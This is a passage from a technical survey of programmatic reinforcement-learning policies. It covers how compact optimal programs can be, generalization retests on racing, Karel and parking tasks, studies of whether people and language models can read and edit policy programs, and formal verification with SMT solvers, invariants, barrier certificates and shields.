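Recht, one of the three researchers, concludes in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that these tasks are considerably easier than people had believed. He suspects that policies succeed more by exploiting approximations in the simulator than by learning a reasonable way to walk. Of 100 training runs on the humanoid, almost a quarter learned slowly even with good settings and produced peculiar gaits. The linear policies' high returns on Hopper and Walker2d are therefore weak evidence about real walking robots.

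### How long an optimal program has to be

The representation gap is provably zero for some simple environments. Shabadi and colleagues studied flat maps divided into polygonal regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. The robot has to reach a target region in as few moves as possible, where a move is a straight line within one region.

A language that assigns one direction to each region is too weak for this. On one of their maps, the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, going right the first time and left the second. Their own language instead uses loops and subgoals. On a map where the robot has to spiral in toward a target in the middle, the program amounts to this:

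```
repeat
    from the lower-left diagonal  → the target if reachable,
                                    otherwise the lower-right diagonal
    from the lower-right diagonal → the upper-right diagonal
    from the upper-right diagonal → the upper-left diagonal
    from the upper-left diagonal  → the lower-left diagonal
until the robot reaches the target
```

Each line also specifies which end of the next diagonal the robot should aim for. The program stays the same length no matter how many times the robot has to go around.

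Shabadi and colleagues proved that if the target is reachable, this language contains an optimal program whose size is at most proportional to R⁴, where R is the number of regions. A map with R regions has at most R² edges, and the program needs at most one loop for each new edge that the path reaches. The mth loop needs at most 12m instructions, so R² loops need at most about 6R⁴ in total. For the spiral, which has five regions, the exact sum is 3,900 instructions, although a single short loop is enough.

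The bound covers the number of instructions but not the number of digits in their coordinates, which can grow with the length of the path. The proof also requires a known map and error-free movement. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the target is reachable.

A reader who wants a short program would accept a few extra moves in exchange for fewer lines. It is still unknown how many moves a given reduction in length adds, and Shabadi and colleagues call this trade-off "a burning question".

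### What happens with more inputs

The wall follower's language has 669,783 programs with up to two levels of nesting. If the robot had 29 sensors like the racing car, instead of two, there would be nearly 2 billion programs within the same nesting limit. Trying them all at one second each would take about 63 years instead of 8 days. The racing search used a sketch to avoid this problem.

Linear policies, which compute each motor command as a weighted sum of the inputs, grow more slowly because each new input adds one weight per motor. Hopper has 11 inputs and three motors, so its linear policy has 33 weights. The humanoid has 376 inputs and 17 motors, so its policy has 6,392. Mania and colleagues needed 1,973 practice runs to reach their target score on Hopper and 142,600 on the humanoid. They could not train the humanoid without first rescaling its inputs.

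The number of training runs needed does not depend only on the number of inputs. Walker2d has 17 inputs and took 24,000 runs, while Ant has 111 and took 20,800. But *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), which trained linear policies to imitate demonstrations, also reports difficulty with the robots that have the most inputs. Its policies were competitive on other walking tasks but not on Ant or the humanoid within a reasonable training time.

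A camera image supplies thousands of inputs, and a condition such as "pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6" gives almost no information about the scene. Most of the programs in the experiments so far therefore received symbolic inputs, such as the positions of the ball and paddle in Pong. A simulator can supply these inputs exactly and without extra work.

A real robot usually has to extract the program's inputs from cameras and other sensors, and errors in this step lower the program's return. Published comparisons rarely include this loss. The extraction step also affects readability because, as Glanois and colleagues point out, people can understand a decision only if they can understand its inputs. Some programs don't need this step, such as the obstacle-avoidance programs that Nordin and Banzhaf evolved on a real robot, but that robot had only a few proximity sensors.

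### Do programs cope better with new conditions?

Programs that perform worse on the training task might still be worth using if they generalized better. Glanois and colleagues write that "one may expect" better generalization from interpretable systems, and the original studies on racing, Karel and parking all reported it. In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues retested all three and found that differences in training explained much of the programs' advantage.

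The newer version of their paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution), appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It names two requirements that closely match the two gaps. The set of possible policies must include one that works under the new conditions, and the search must be able to find it. The paper argues that networks and programs both met the first requirement in these tests, but that the networks in the original studies failed the second because of how researchers had trained them.

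#### Racing: a more cautious reward

The racing networks learned from a reward that can be written as

v × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the center line. The constant β, which was 1 in the original experiments, sets the weight on forward progress. Suppose that d is 1 at the edge of the track and the car points straight ahead. Driving faster then raises the reward anywhere on the track if β is 1, but only in the middle half if β is 0.5. Outside the middle half, slowing down raises the reward. On the center line, driving faster raises the reward at angles up to 45 degrees if β is 1 and up to 27 degrees if β is 0.5.

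Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with β at 0.5. The table compares their average lap times with the original results. G-Track-1 is another name for CG-Speedway-1, and the percentages are the shares of networks that finished each new track:

| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
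| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages include only networks that had learned to finish their training track, 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Only about 30% of all the trained networks finished any given new track. All three NDPS programs finished theirs, so the programs may still be more reliable, but three runs are too few to be sure. An engineer could also discard most of the bad networks after one lap of the training track.

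The retest also lowers the estimate of how much performance is lost by using a program. On Aalborg, the NDPS program was 45% slower than a network that crashed on every new track, but only about 10% slower than the networks that could drive other tracks too. On G-Track-1, the program was faster than these more cautious networks. Part of the original 13% and 45% gaps therefore came from driving carefully, which slows networks down too.

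One result from PROPEL fits Rajabpour and colleagues' suspicion that faster programs would also fail on new tracks. PROPEL's programs trained on Aalborg were faster there than those from NDPS, but more than half of them crashed on Alpine-2, which all three of the original NDPS programs trained on Aalborg had finished. This comparison covers only one new track, and the two sets of programs come from different studies.

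#### Karel: the same few inputs on every grid

In the Karel experiments, policies were trained on 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 grids and then tested on 100 by 100 grids. The programs used only the robot's local sensors, while one of the original neural policies received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the local sensor readings and the robot's last action. The last action helps distinguish situations in which the sensors can give identical readings, such as going up and going down a staircase.

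These are the average returns on the large grids, with a maximum of 1:

| Task | LEAPS program | Network with whole grid | Recurrent network with local sensors | Simple network with local sensors and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
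| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simple network's small number of possible inputs helps explain its success. Its four true-or-false sensors have 16 possible combinations, and with five possible last actions that makes 80 inputs. A larger grid adds no new ones, so a network that has learned the right response to all 80 never receives an unfamiliar input. The network that was given the whole grid received arrangements that were absent from its training. The simple network's whole policy could also be printed as a table with 80 rows.

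*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a theory of this effect. It also points out that no amount of data or computation will help if the test task differs too much from the training task.

The recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, also had sparse inputs and still failed, so sparse inputs alone were not enough. It often failed even on the small grids, probably because recurrent networks are harder to train. In three of the tasks, the new networks also trained on every possible starting arrangement, which may have helped. On Harvester, the simple network reached only 0.59 even on small grids.

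#### Parking: the answer depends on the measure

For the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with the method of Inala and colleagues and 15 neural policies with deep Q-learning. The gap between the two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. They tried each policy from 100 starting positions in both settings:

| Result | State machines | Neural policies |
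|---|---|---|
| Average success in training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 tighter positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The state machines' performance fell less when the spaces became tighter, but mainly because most of them had not learned to park in the first place. Two state machines solved every test position, and no network did. That difference could easily be chance, since two successes assigned at random among the 45 policies would both go to state machines 44% of the time.

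An engineer who can train many policies and keep the best one will care more about complete success than about the average. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) builds this preference into its search by scoring each program by its worst result over several randomly generated game levels. A lucky level cannot inflate the score, and the search can drop a program as soon as one result falls below the best program's score.

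#### Sparse mazes: a task that needs memory

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show what programs do best. In the standard Karel maze, for example, the robot can follow the wall on its right. They therefore designed a maze with corridors two squares wide, where following the wall no longer works and the robot needs to remember where it has been. Recurrent networks can store this information in principle, but in practice they have difficulty learning structures such as queues.

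FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs and an evaluator scores them, produced a breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This standard algorithm examines every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It keeps the squares it still has to examine in a queue. The program scored 1.00 on mazes of both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 squares. A recurrent network averaged 0.09 on the smaller mazes and 0.11 on the larger ones over 30 training runs.

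The FunSearch result comes from a single run, and the comparison is uneven. The prompt included instructions for reading the position of every wall, the robot and the goal, so the program could plan the entire route before the robot moved. As the paper describes the task, the network could sense only the squares next to the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search has to "jump around" between distant squares, which a robot exploring an unknown maze cannot do. Their experiment shows that program search can find an algorithm that works on mazes of any size, but a fair test would have to give the network the map as well.

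## Whether people can read and edit policy programs

Researchers who call a policy program readable usually print it and let readers judge. Verma and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that interpretability is hard to show by experiment, and few researchers have tried. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that claim people can interpret temporal logic specifications. In none of those papers did anyone but the authors try to interpret the specifications.

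"Reading" a program can mean several things, and each needs its own test:

| Ability | Test | With the wall follower |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Give the reader some sensor readings and count the correct answers | At 25 in front and 15 on the right, it spins left |
| Summarize the whole policy | Have someone else rebuild the policy from the reader's description, then compare how the two behave | "Keeps a wall on its right and turns left at obstacles" |
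| Find a fault | Mix faulty programs with sound ones, then count missed faults and false alarms | In an empty hall, it circles until the battery runs out |
| Make a change | Ask for a new behavior, run the edited program, and check that the rest still works | Turn away from obstacles at 50 cm instead of 30 |

A reader can have one of these abilities without the others. Anyone can work out the wall follower's next action in seconds, but a reader could predict every action correctly and still miss the endless circling, because it isn't visible in any single decision.

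### Two senses of simulatability

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy does. The term comes from Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) takes two senses of it from Lipton, the effort of computing one action and the effort of reading the entire policy.

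A decision tree can be much larger than the part of it used to choose one action. The wall follower with 255 conditions, for example, checks only eight of them to choose an action. In a neural network or a weighted sum, nearly every weight affects every action, so computing one action means going through almost the whole policy.

Glanois and colleagues list decomposability separately from simulatability because a reader can simulate a program without knowing what its parts mean. Decomposability requires every input, constant and calculation to make intuitive sense. For example, a one-line program with an obscure input is easy to simulate but not decomposable.

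### Scoring 40,000 policies without readers

User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could substitute for them. They distilled trained neural networks for 16 tasks into about 40,000 policies, which were linear policies, decision trees, trees whose conditions combine inputs, and very small neural networks. About 35,000 of the policies were for simple control problems such as CartPole, and only about 400 were for Atari games.

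They then rewrote policies as plain Python that runs one step after another, without libraries or operations on whole lists of numbers. This is a linear policy for mountain car, the task with the weak car in a valley:

```
left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
coast = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
take the action with the highest score
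```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.03, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes the car right, the direction it is already moving. A reader can work out the action for any position and velocity with six multiplications. But few readers would see at a glance from the code that the policy mostly pushes in the direction of motion, or that it coasts when the car is high on the right and already fast.

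The time the Python program takes to choose one action approximates the effort of computing an action by hand, and its size in bytes approximates the effort of reading the whole program. Without the rewriting, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of size.

Trees ran faster than networks, but small networks could be smaller in size than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy gave the best trade-off between reward and simplicity on every task. A network was best for Lunar Lander and a tree for Pong.

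No distilled policy scored the 2,000 points that counted as solving Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretable policies are hard to find when there are many inputs. But all the policies were made by copying a network, and this method can miss good programs that the language can express.

The evidence for the two measurements is indirect, because no new readers took part. Kohler and colleagues instead checked that the results agreed with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations and judged models differently depending on their size. They also found that simpler networks took less time to verify.

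A computer's effort may not match a person's. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.03 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but a person finds the multiplication harder. A program's size in bytes can also increase as it becomes easier to read, as when "position" replaces "s[0]". The comparison also left out programs with loops, whose rewritten versions could change length from one step to the next. Its results therefore don't cover Karel programs or the breadth-first search from the maze experiment.

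### What happened when people were asked

The same group had asked people directly a year earlier, in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024). The paper presented INTERPRETER, which distills a network into a decision tree and prints the tree as Python. Each condition in the tree can test one input or the difference between two.

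Nineteen machine learning practitioners compared an INTERPRETER program for Pong with policies from three other methods, one of which used long polynomials. They rated each policy from 0 to 10 on questions such as whether they could follow how it chose an action and whether they could easily correct it. INTERPRETER scored highest for explainability, interpretability and trust.

However, the instructions told participants that they did "not have to carefully read" the policies and only needed to understand the principle of each. Nobody had to predict an action or find a mistake, so the ratings measure how readable the programs looked, much like the students' opinions of the MLES programs.

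Siu and colleagues ran a test with right and wrong answers, although their participants read specifications, not policies. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each question showed the starting positions and a rule in signal temporal logic, which extends linear temporal logic with time limits and numerical thresholds. The opponents, if there were any, never moved. Participants had to choose among three answers:

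- every plan that obeys the rule wins the game, so the rule is valid;
- some plan that obeys the rule loses;
- no plan can obey the rule.

Sixty-two people answered 30 questions each and earned money for every correct answer. On average they got 45% right, compared with 33% for random guessing. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to get about 50%.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols alone do not explain the difficulty.

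Participants judged most valid rules correctly, but they made the more dangerous mistake of accepting most of the rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who said they were familiar with the field were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

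Checking a single case seems easier. In an earlier experiment by Greenman and others, participants judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own study. The two studies are not closely comparable, because the earlier participants had experience with logic and chose between only two answers. Still, the result is consistent with people finding it easier to predict one action than to find a fault that may appear in any of thousands of situations.

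A policy program may be easier to check than these rules, because it specifies one action for each situation, whereas a rule can allow many plans. The study still matters for policies, because a proof that a policy meets its specification is only useful to someone who understands that specification.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, automated the test for summaries. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in ordinary language. A second tries to rebuild the program from that explanation and a description of the programming language. A third rejects explanations that use programming jargon, since the first could otherwise restate the code line by line. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, taking the best of five attempts.

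They tried this on 20 programs that a search had found for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources, build units and fight. To make the programs harder to read, they added lines that do not affect behavior. The last row shows how well a different program from the same set, picked at random, matched the original:

| Program given to GPT-4 | Same actions | Same match results |
|---|---|---|
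| Original | 94% | 84% |
| With 10 useless lines | 87% | 71% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73% | 49% |
| None (another program picked at random) | 73% | 62% |

With 23 useless lines added, the rebuilt programs were no closer to the originals than a random pick. The example that Bashir and colleagues print has ten lines, so adding 23 would more than triple its length. Useless lines had less effect on Java programs that people had written. Adding 71 lowered the match on actions from 98% to 85%.

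GPT-4 may have more information about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program, or less about an unusual programming language than the engineer who designed it. Newer models would probably recognize the useless lines more easily, which would raise the scores without making the programs any clearer to people. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

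### Names, length and constants that interact

The small networks in the 2025 comparison were also written in plain Python, in the same format as the trees. Bashir and colleagues point out that any neural network is a program in a language that allows layers and nodes. Writing a policy as code therefore does little to guarantee that people can read or edit it. Three other things seem to matter more.

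Whether people can read a policy program depends partly on whether its names and expressions mean anything. The variables in INTERPRETER's program for Seaquest have readable names, such as "Shark_0.y". But one condition subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position and checks whether the result is above 1.24. This difference has no meaning in the game. Kohler and colleagues defend such differences as distances along one axis, but that only applies to expressions like "player's height minus ball's height". The Pong program returns "LEFT" and "RIGHT", although the paddle only moves up and down.

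INTERPRETER also copied a human expert's policy for fertilizing maize. The expert follows a fixed schedule of 27 units of fertilizer 39 days after sowing, 35 units at 45 days, and 54 units at 80 days. The program chose the same amounts in every test, but its conditions compare quantities such as "nitrogen minus days since planting" with −17.5, so a farmer could work out each action from the program without discovering the schedule. An agricultural expert did confirm that the program's most important inputs made sense.

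Longer programs are harder to read because the reader must check each line before ignoring it. The useless lines in the MicroRTS experiment were artificial, but evolved programs also accumulate useless code (bloat), and the best program in the steel-rolling study has a branch that can never run.

Constants that interact can make even a three-line program hard to understand. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, searched for programs that schedule factory jobs, each of which has to pass through several machines. At every step, the program picks one of five standard rules for choosing the next job. This one uses three of them:

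```
if 1.00 + 0.79 × load balance − 0.84 × free machines
        + 1.20 × ready operations − 0.84 × job balance
        − 1.84 × operation balance > 0
    then most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24 × load balance + 1.66 × free machines
        + 1.35 × ready operations − 1.98 × job balance
        + 1.46 × operation balance > 0
    then fewest operations remaining
else shortest operation
```

If all five inputs are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If operation balance rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. The switch happens at an operation balance of about 0.63, or about 0.40 if all the machines are free, so a reader can't find the switch point by looking at any single constant.

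An edit can also affect other parts of the program. If a manager raises the 1.00 in the first condition to 1.20, the program in the example goes back to "most work remaining". "Fewest operations remaining" then applies less often, although its own condition is unchanged.

Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT-4.1 explain this program. The explanation correctly listed which way several inputs push the decision. According to its summary, the program favors "most work remaining" when many operations are available "and resources are balanced". But the three "balance" inputs have misleading names, because each is zero when everything is even and rises with unevenness. Load balance has a positive weight, so uneven machine loads make this rule more likely, and the summary is backward if "resources" means machines. The prompt included the formulas for all the inputs. Hu and colleagues did not test the program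 or the explanation on people, but they call such a test a valuable next step.

### Edits by people who know the program

Kohler and colleagues changed several INTERPRETER programs by hand. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the reward comes from shooting enemies, so neither the network nor the program copied from it surfaced with the divers it had picked up. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

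In Pong, one of the program's conditions depended on the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two are almost perfectly correlated during training, so the mistake did no harm then, but it would matter against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. Replacing "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y" prevented the loss of performance against that opponent and left the score in the normal game about the same. Fixing the same fault in a neural policy had required hiding the opponent and retraining.

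These are good examples of local edits, but the editors had built the system and knew what to look for. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found the Pong fault in other policies. The results do not show how often a newcomer would find the right line to edit.

### Corrections in plain language

A supervisor may not need to read a program to change it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes programs for a robot arm. The programs call ready-made functions that detect objects, plan grasps and move the arm. When the robot fails, a person says what went wrong. The model uses this comment and a record of the run to revise the code, and stores the lesson in a skill library that it reads before writing later programs.

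Here is what happened when a supervisor told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go so high that the box would fall. The model wrote a general skill for placing objects:

```
move to the estimated position above the surface
move down up to 25 cm, stopping at a contact force of 5 newtons
open the gripper
move up and away
```

Chen and colleagues tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks with a real arm, ten runs each. An expert first gave up to five corrections per task. In another version, a model that can interpret images gave the corrections instead. The table also includes Code as Policies, which writes its program once, and π0.5, a neural policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements:

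| Task | Human corrections | Model's corrections | Code as Policies | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Block into basket | 70% | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| Baseball into bucket | 100% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 80% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 70% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Close a drawer | 90% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a cloth | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
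| Uncover a banana and move it | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 81% | 38% | 18% | 36% |

Code as Policies and π0.5 had no chance to improve on each task, so their results are weak evidence about the value of corrections. Comparing human corrections with model corrections is more informative. People could see, for example, that the gripper was letting go too far above a surface because the depth camera was wrong, which is hard to tell from the camera images.

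Six people then used the system themselves. They taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table, and later to stand a pasta box upright on a shelf. With an empty skill library, the robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. With the skills from the person's own earlier session, it needed 0.83, and three of the six people did not have to correct it.

When the robot received no corrections during the second task, it failed for all six people if the library was empty. With the skills from the first task in the library, it succeeded for four. The number of earlier corrections seemed to matter, since the robot succeeded for all three people who had given at least two but for only one of the three who had given a single correction. If the robot grasps an object by luck during teaching, it needs no correction, so no skill is added to the library. The study had only six people and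 two similar tasks, so it cannot show whether a skill learned in one task might do harm in a very different one.

The participants watched the robot and never had to read its code, so the experiment tests only whether people can make a change. Reading the code could still have been useful, because the printed code for placing an object opens the gripper without checking whether the arm has touched anything. Unless the function that lowers the arm reports an error, the robot will drop the box whenever the shelf is more than 25 cm below, which the supervisor had told it not to do.

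## Proving properties of a policy program

Some properties, such as "the output never exceeds 5", concern only the program. Proving that the robot never hits a wall also requires a model of how the robot moves, because that property depends on the program running in its environment. The proofs for the racing programs in earlier sections concerned only the programs. The model checking of behavior trees included the environment, but only with a finite number of states. A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so its states usually cannot be listed.

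### Turning a program into constraints

This three-line program computes a motor command u from an error x between −10 and 10:

```
if x > 4 then u = 0.5 × x
else if x > −4 then u = x + 1
else u = −3
```

To prove that u never exceeds 5, one describes what a violation would look like. Each branch becomes an alternative that combines the conditions leading to it with the value it computes:

- −10 ≤ x ≤ 10
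- (x > 4 and u = 0.5x) or (−4 < x ≤ 4 and u = x + 1) or (x ≤ −4 and u = −3)
- u > 5

An SMT solver searches for an x and a u that satisfy all three lines. In the first alternative, 0.5x > 5 requires x to be above 10, which the first line rules out. In the second, x + 1 > 5 requires x to be above 4, but this branch runs only when x is at most 4. The third requires −3 > 5, which is false. No violation exists. This is a proof because every permitted x takes one of the three branches, and the algebra covers all the values in a branch at once.

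If the first threshold were 4.5 instead of 4, the program would still pass a test on every whole number from −10 to 10, but the solver would find a violation, such as x = 4.25, where u is 5.25.

When a solver such as Z3 finds that a few comparisons contradict each other, it records the contradiction and skips every other combination that contains it. Twenty if-statements in a row make more than a million paths, so this can save a lot of work compared with checking each path separately.

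### Proving that a robot never leaves an interval

Suppose a robot's position x changes at each step by 0.1u + w, where u is the command and w is a disturbance of at most 0.05 in either direction. The policy is u = −x. The robot starts between −1 and 1 and must stay in that range.

The next position is x − 0.1x + w, or 0.9x + w. If x lies within 1 of zero, then 0.9x lies within 0.9 of zero, and the disturbance can shift it by at most 0.05. The next position therefore lies within 0.95 of zero, which is inside the interval. The same argument applies to every later step, so the robot never leaves the interval.

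The interval is an inductive invariant. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, give three conditions for such a set:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- Every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

An SMT solver can check the third condition by searching for values of x and w within their limits that put 0.9x + w outside the interval. The check covers only one step, but passing it proves safety for runs of any length.

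The positions within 0.5 of zero also form an invariant, since 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The positions within 0.4 do not, because the robot can get from 0.4 to 0.41. If the disturbance could reach 0.2, the original interval would no longer be an invariant, because the robot could get from 1 to 1.1.

The set of all safe states is often not an invariant. A pendulum that must stay within 90 degrees of upright is still safe at 89 degrees, but if it is falling fast, the next step may take it past the limit. The invariant has to leave out such states, and finding a suitable set is usually the hard part.

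### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A pendulum can safely lean further if it is already swinging back toward upright, so its invariant must relate angle to speed. A barrier certificate defines such an invariant with a function E of the state. E is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never rises from one step to the next. E therefore stays at or below zero throughout every run, so no run reaches an unsafe state. For the robot without its disturbance, E = x² − 1 works because each step multiplies x² by 0.81.

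The rule that E never rises is stricter than an invariant requires. When the robot is at zero, the disturbance can raise E from −1 to −0.9975, although the robot still cannot leave the interval. But the strict rule makes E easier to find. If E is a sum of terms such as x² and x³ with unknown coefficients, the rule is linear in those coefficients.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at its goal. V is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the undisturbed robot, V = x² works because it shrinks by 19% per step. With the disturbance, x² is guaranteed to fall only while the robot is more than 0.5 from zero, so the robot may never settle at zero itself.

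### What VIPER's trees provably do

Bastani and colleagues proved four properties of decision trees that VIPER had copied from an oracle:

| Property | Tree | Model of the environment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never loses a simplified Pong | 31 nodes before repair | Exact | Under 5 seconds |
| Keeps the pole up on a moving cart for 10 steps | 3 nodes | Linear approximation | 1.5 seconds |
| Brings cart and pole to rest | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | Polynomial approximation | 3.9 seconds |
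| Keeps its action in Atari Pong when the inputs change slightly | 769 nodes | None needed | Under 2.9 seconds per state |

In the simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the ball bounces without losing speed. The field is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball moves at least 1 unit up or down per step. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. A missed ball would end the game and never return, so the tree never loses. The solver received 40 copies of the game's variables, one per step, with constraints linking each copy to the next.

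The original tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a game that it loses. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, and Z3 proved that either one is enough. One adds a condition at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in this situation. The other keeps the tree unchanged and lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9.

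The safety proof for the cart covers much less. It shows that the pole stays up for the first 10 steps of a 200-step run if every starting value is within 0.05 of zero. It also uses a linear approximation of the motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

Bastani and colleagues needed a different tree to prove that the cart and pole come to rest. The reward only required the pole to stay up, and neither the first tree nor its neural oracle was stable. They therefore built a new tree that copied a controller computed from the model by a standard engineering method. They then found a Lyapunov function for the formula in the leaf that handles states near the goal. The proof covers every starting state within 0.03 of the goal in each variable.

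Their general argument for such trees has a gap. The Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles if this one formula stays in control, but a run could still cross into states where the tree uses another leaf. Restricting the claim to states where V is below some limit can close the gap, if the limit is low enough that all these states belong to the same leaf. V never rises, so no run that starts in these states can leave that leaf.

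The last property in the table, robustness, can be worked out by hand for the wall follower. At readings of 80 cm in front and 35 cm on the right, it curves right. The action changes only if the front reading falls to 30 cm or the right reading falls to 20 cm, so sensor errors below 15 cm have no effect. For a larger tree, a program calculates the distance from the current state to each leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. Bastani and colleagues did this for five Atari Pong states and found distances from 0.5 to 2.8. They had no model of the game, so they could not prove that the tree wins.

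The verification tool Reluplex checked a neural policy in the same five states, taking 12 to 649 seconds on four and timing out after an hour on the fifth. Kohler and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, because trees and networks require very different software.

### Adding a branch for each failed proof

Bastani and colleagues trained their trees first and checked them afterward. Zhu and colleagues made the proof part of the search. Their method starts from a trained neural policy, a model of the environment, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The sketch is a weighted sum of the state variables, and the method works like this:

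1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet, and take a region of starting states around it.
2. Fit the weights so that the program imitates the network in the states the program reaches, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
3. Search for a barrier certificate for this program, usually a polynomial of degree four.
4. If the search fails, halve the size of the region and go back to step 2. If it succeeds, store the program together with its invariant.
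5. Use Z3 to look for a starting state outside all the stored invariants. If there is one, go back to step 1 with that state. Otherwise, stop.

The result is a chain of branches. Each branch tests whether the state lies in one invariant and, if so, runs that invariant's program.

One example is an oscillator with position x and velocity y. Both must stay between −5 and 5, and the oscillator starts with x within 2.5 of zero and y within 2. The first program found was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant left out the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2, so the method fitted a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, around that state. Together, the two invariants cover all the starting states:

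```
if E1(x, y) ≤ 0 then 0.39x − 1.41y
else if E2(x, y) ≤ 0 then 0.88x − 2.34y
else stop: unsafe
```

The actions are easy to read, but the conditions are not. E1 begins 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² and continues for nine more terms. An engineer could check by hand that E1 is positive (about 1,129) at the uncovered state, but would learn little from the formula about when the oscillator is safe.

The method may also run forever, since it can keep halving the region without finding a proof. A failed search doesn't mean the program is unsafe, because an invariant may exist that the chosen kind of polynomial cannot express.

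### Using the verified program as a shield

The proof covers the program but not the network it imitates, which usually performs better. Zhu and colleagues therefore run both, in an arrangement called a shield. At each step, the model predicts where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state lies inside the invariant, the system takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the verified program's action.

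They tested it on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The table shows six of them. "Added time" is how much longer the shielded policy takes to run than the network alone:

| Task | Variables | Failures without shield | Branches | Time to find program | Added time | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 3 | 0 | 1 | 68 s | 2.03% | 0 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 s | 9.65% | 65 |
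| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 998 s | 5.62% | 1,799 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 185 s | 4.66% | 236 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 s | 6.05% | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 618 s | 21.31% | 93,703 |

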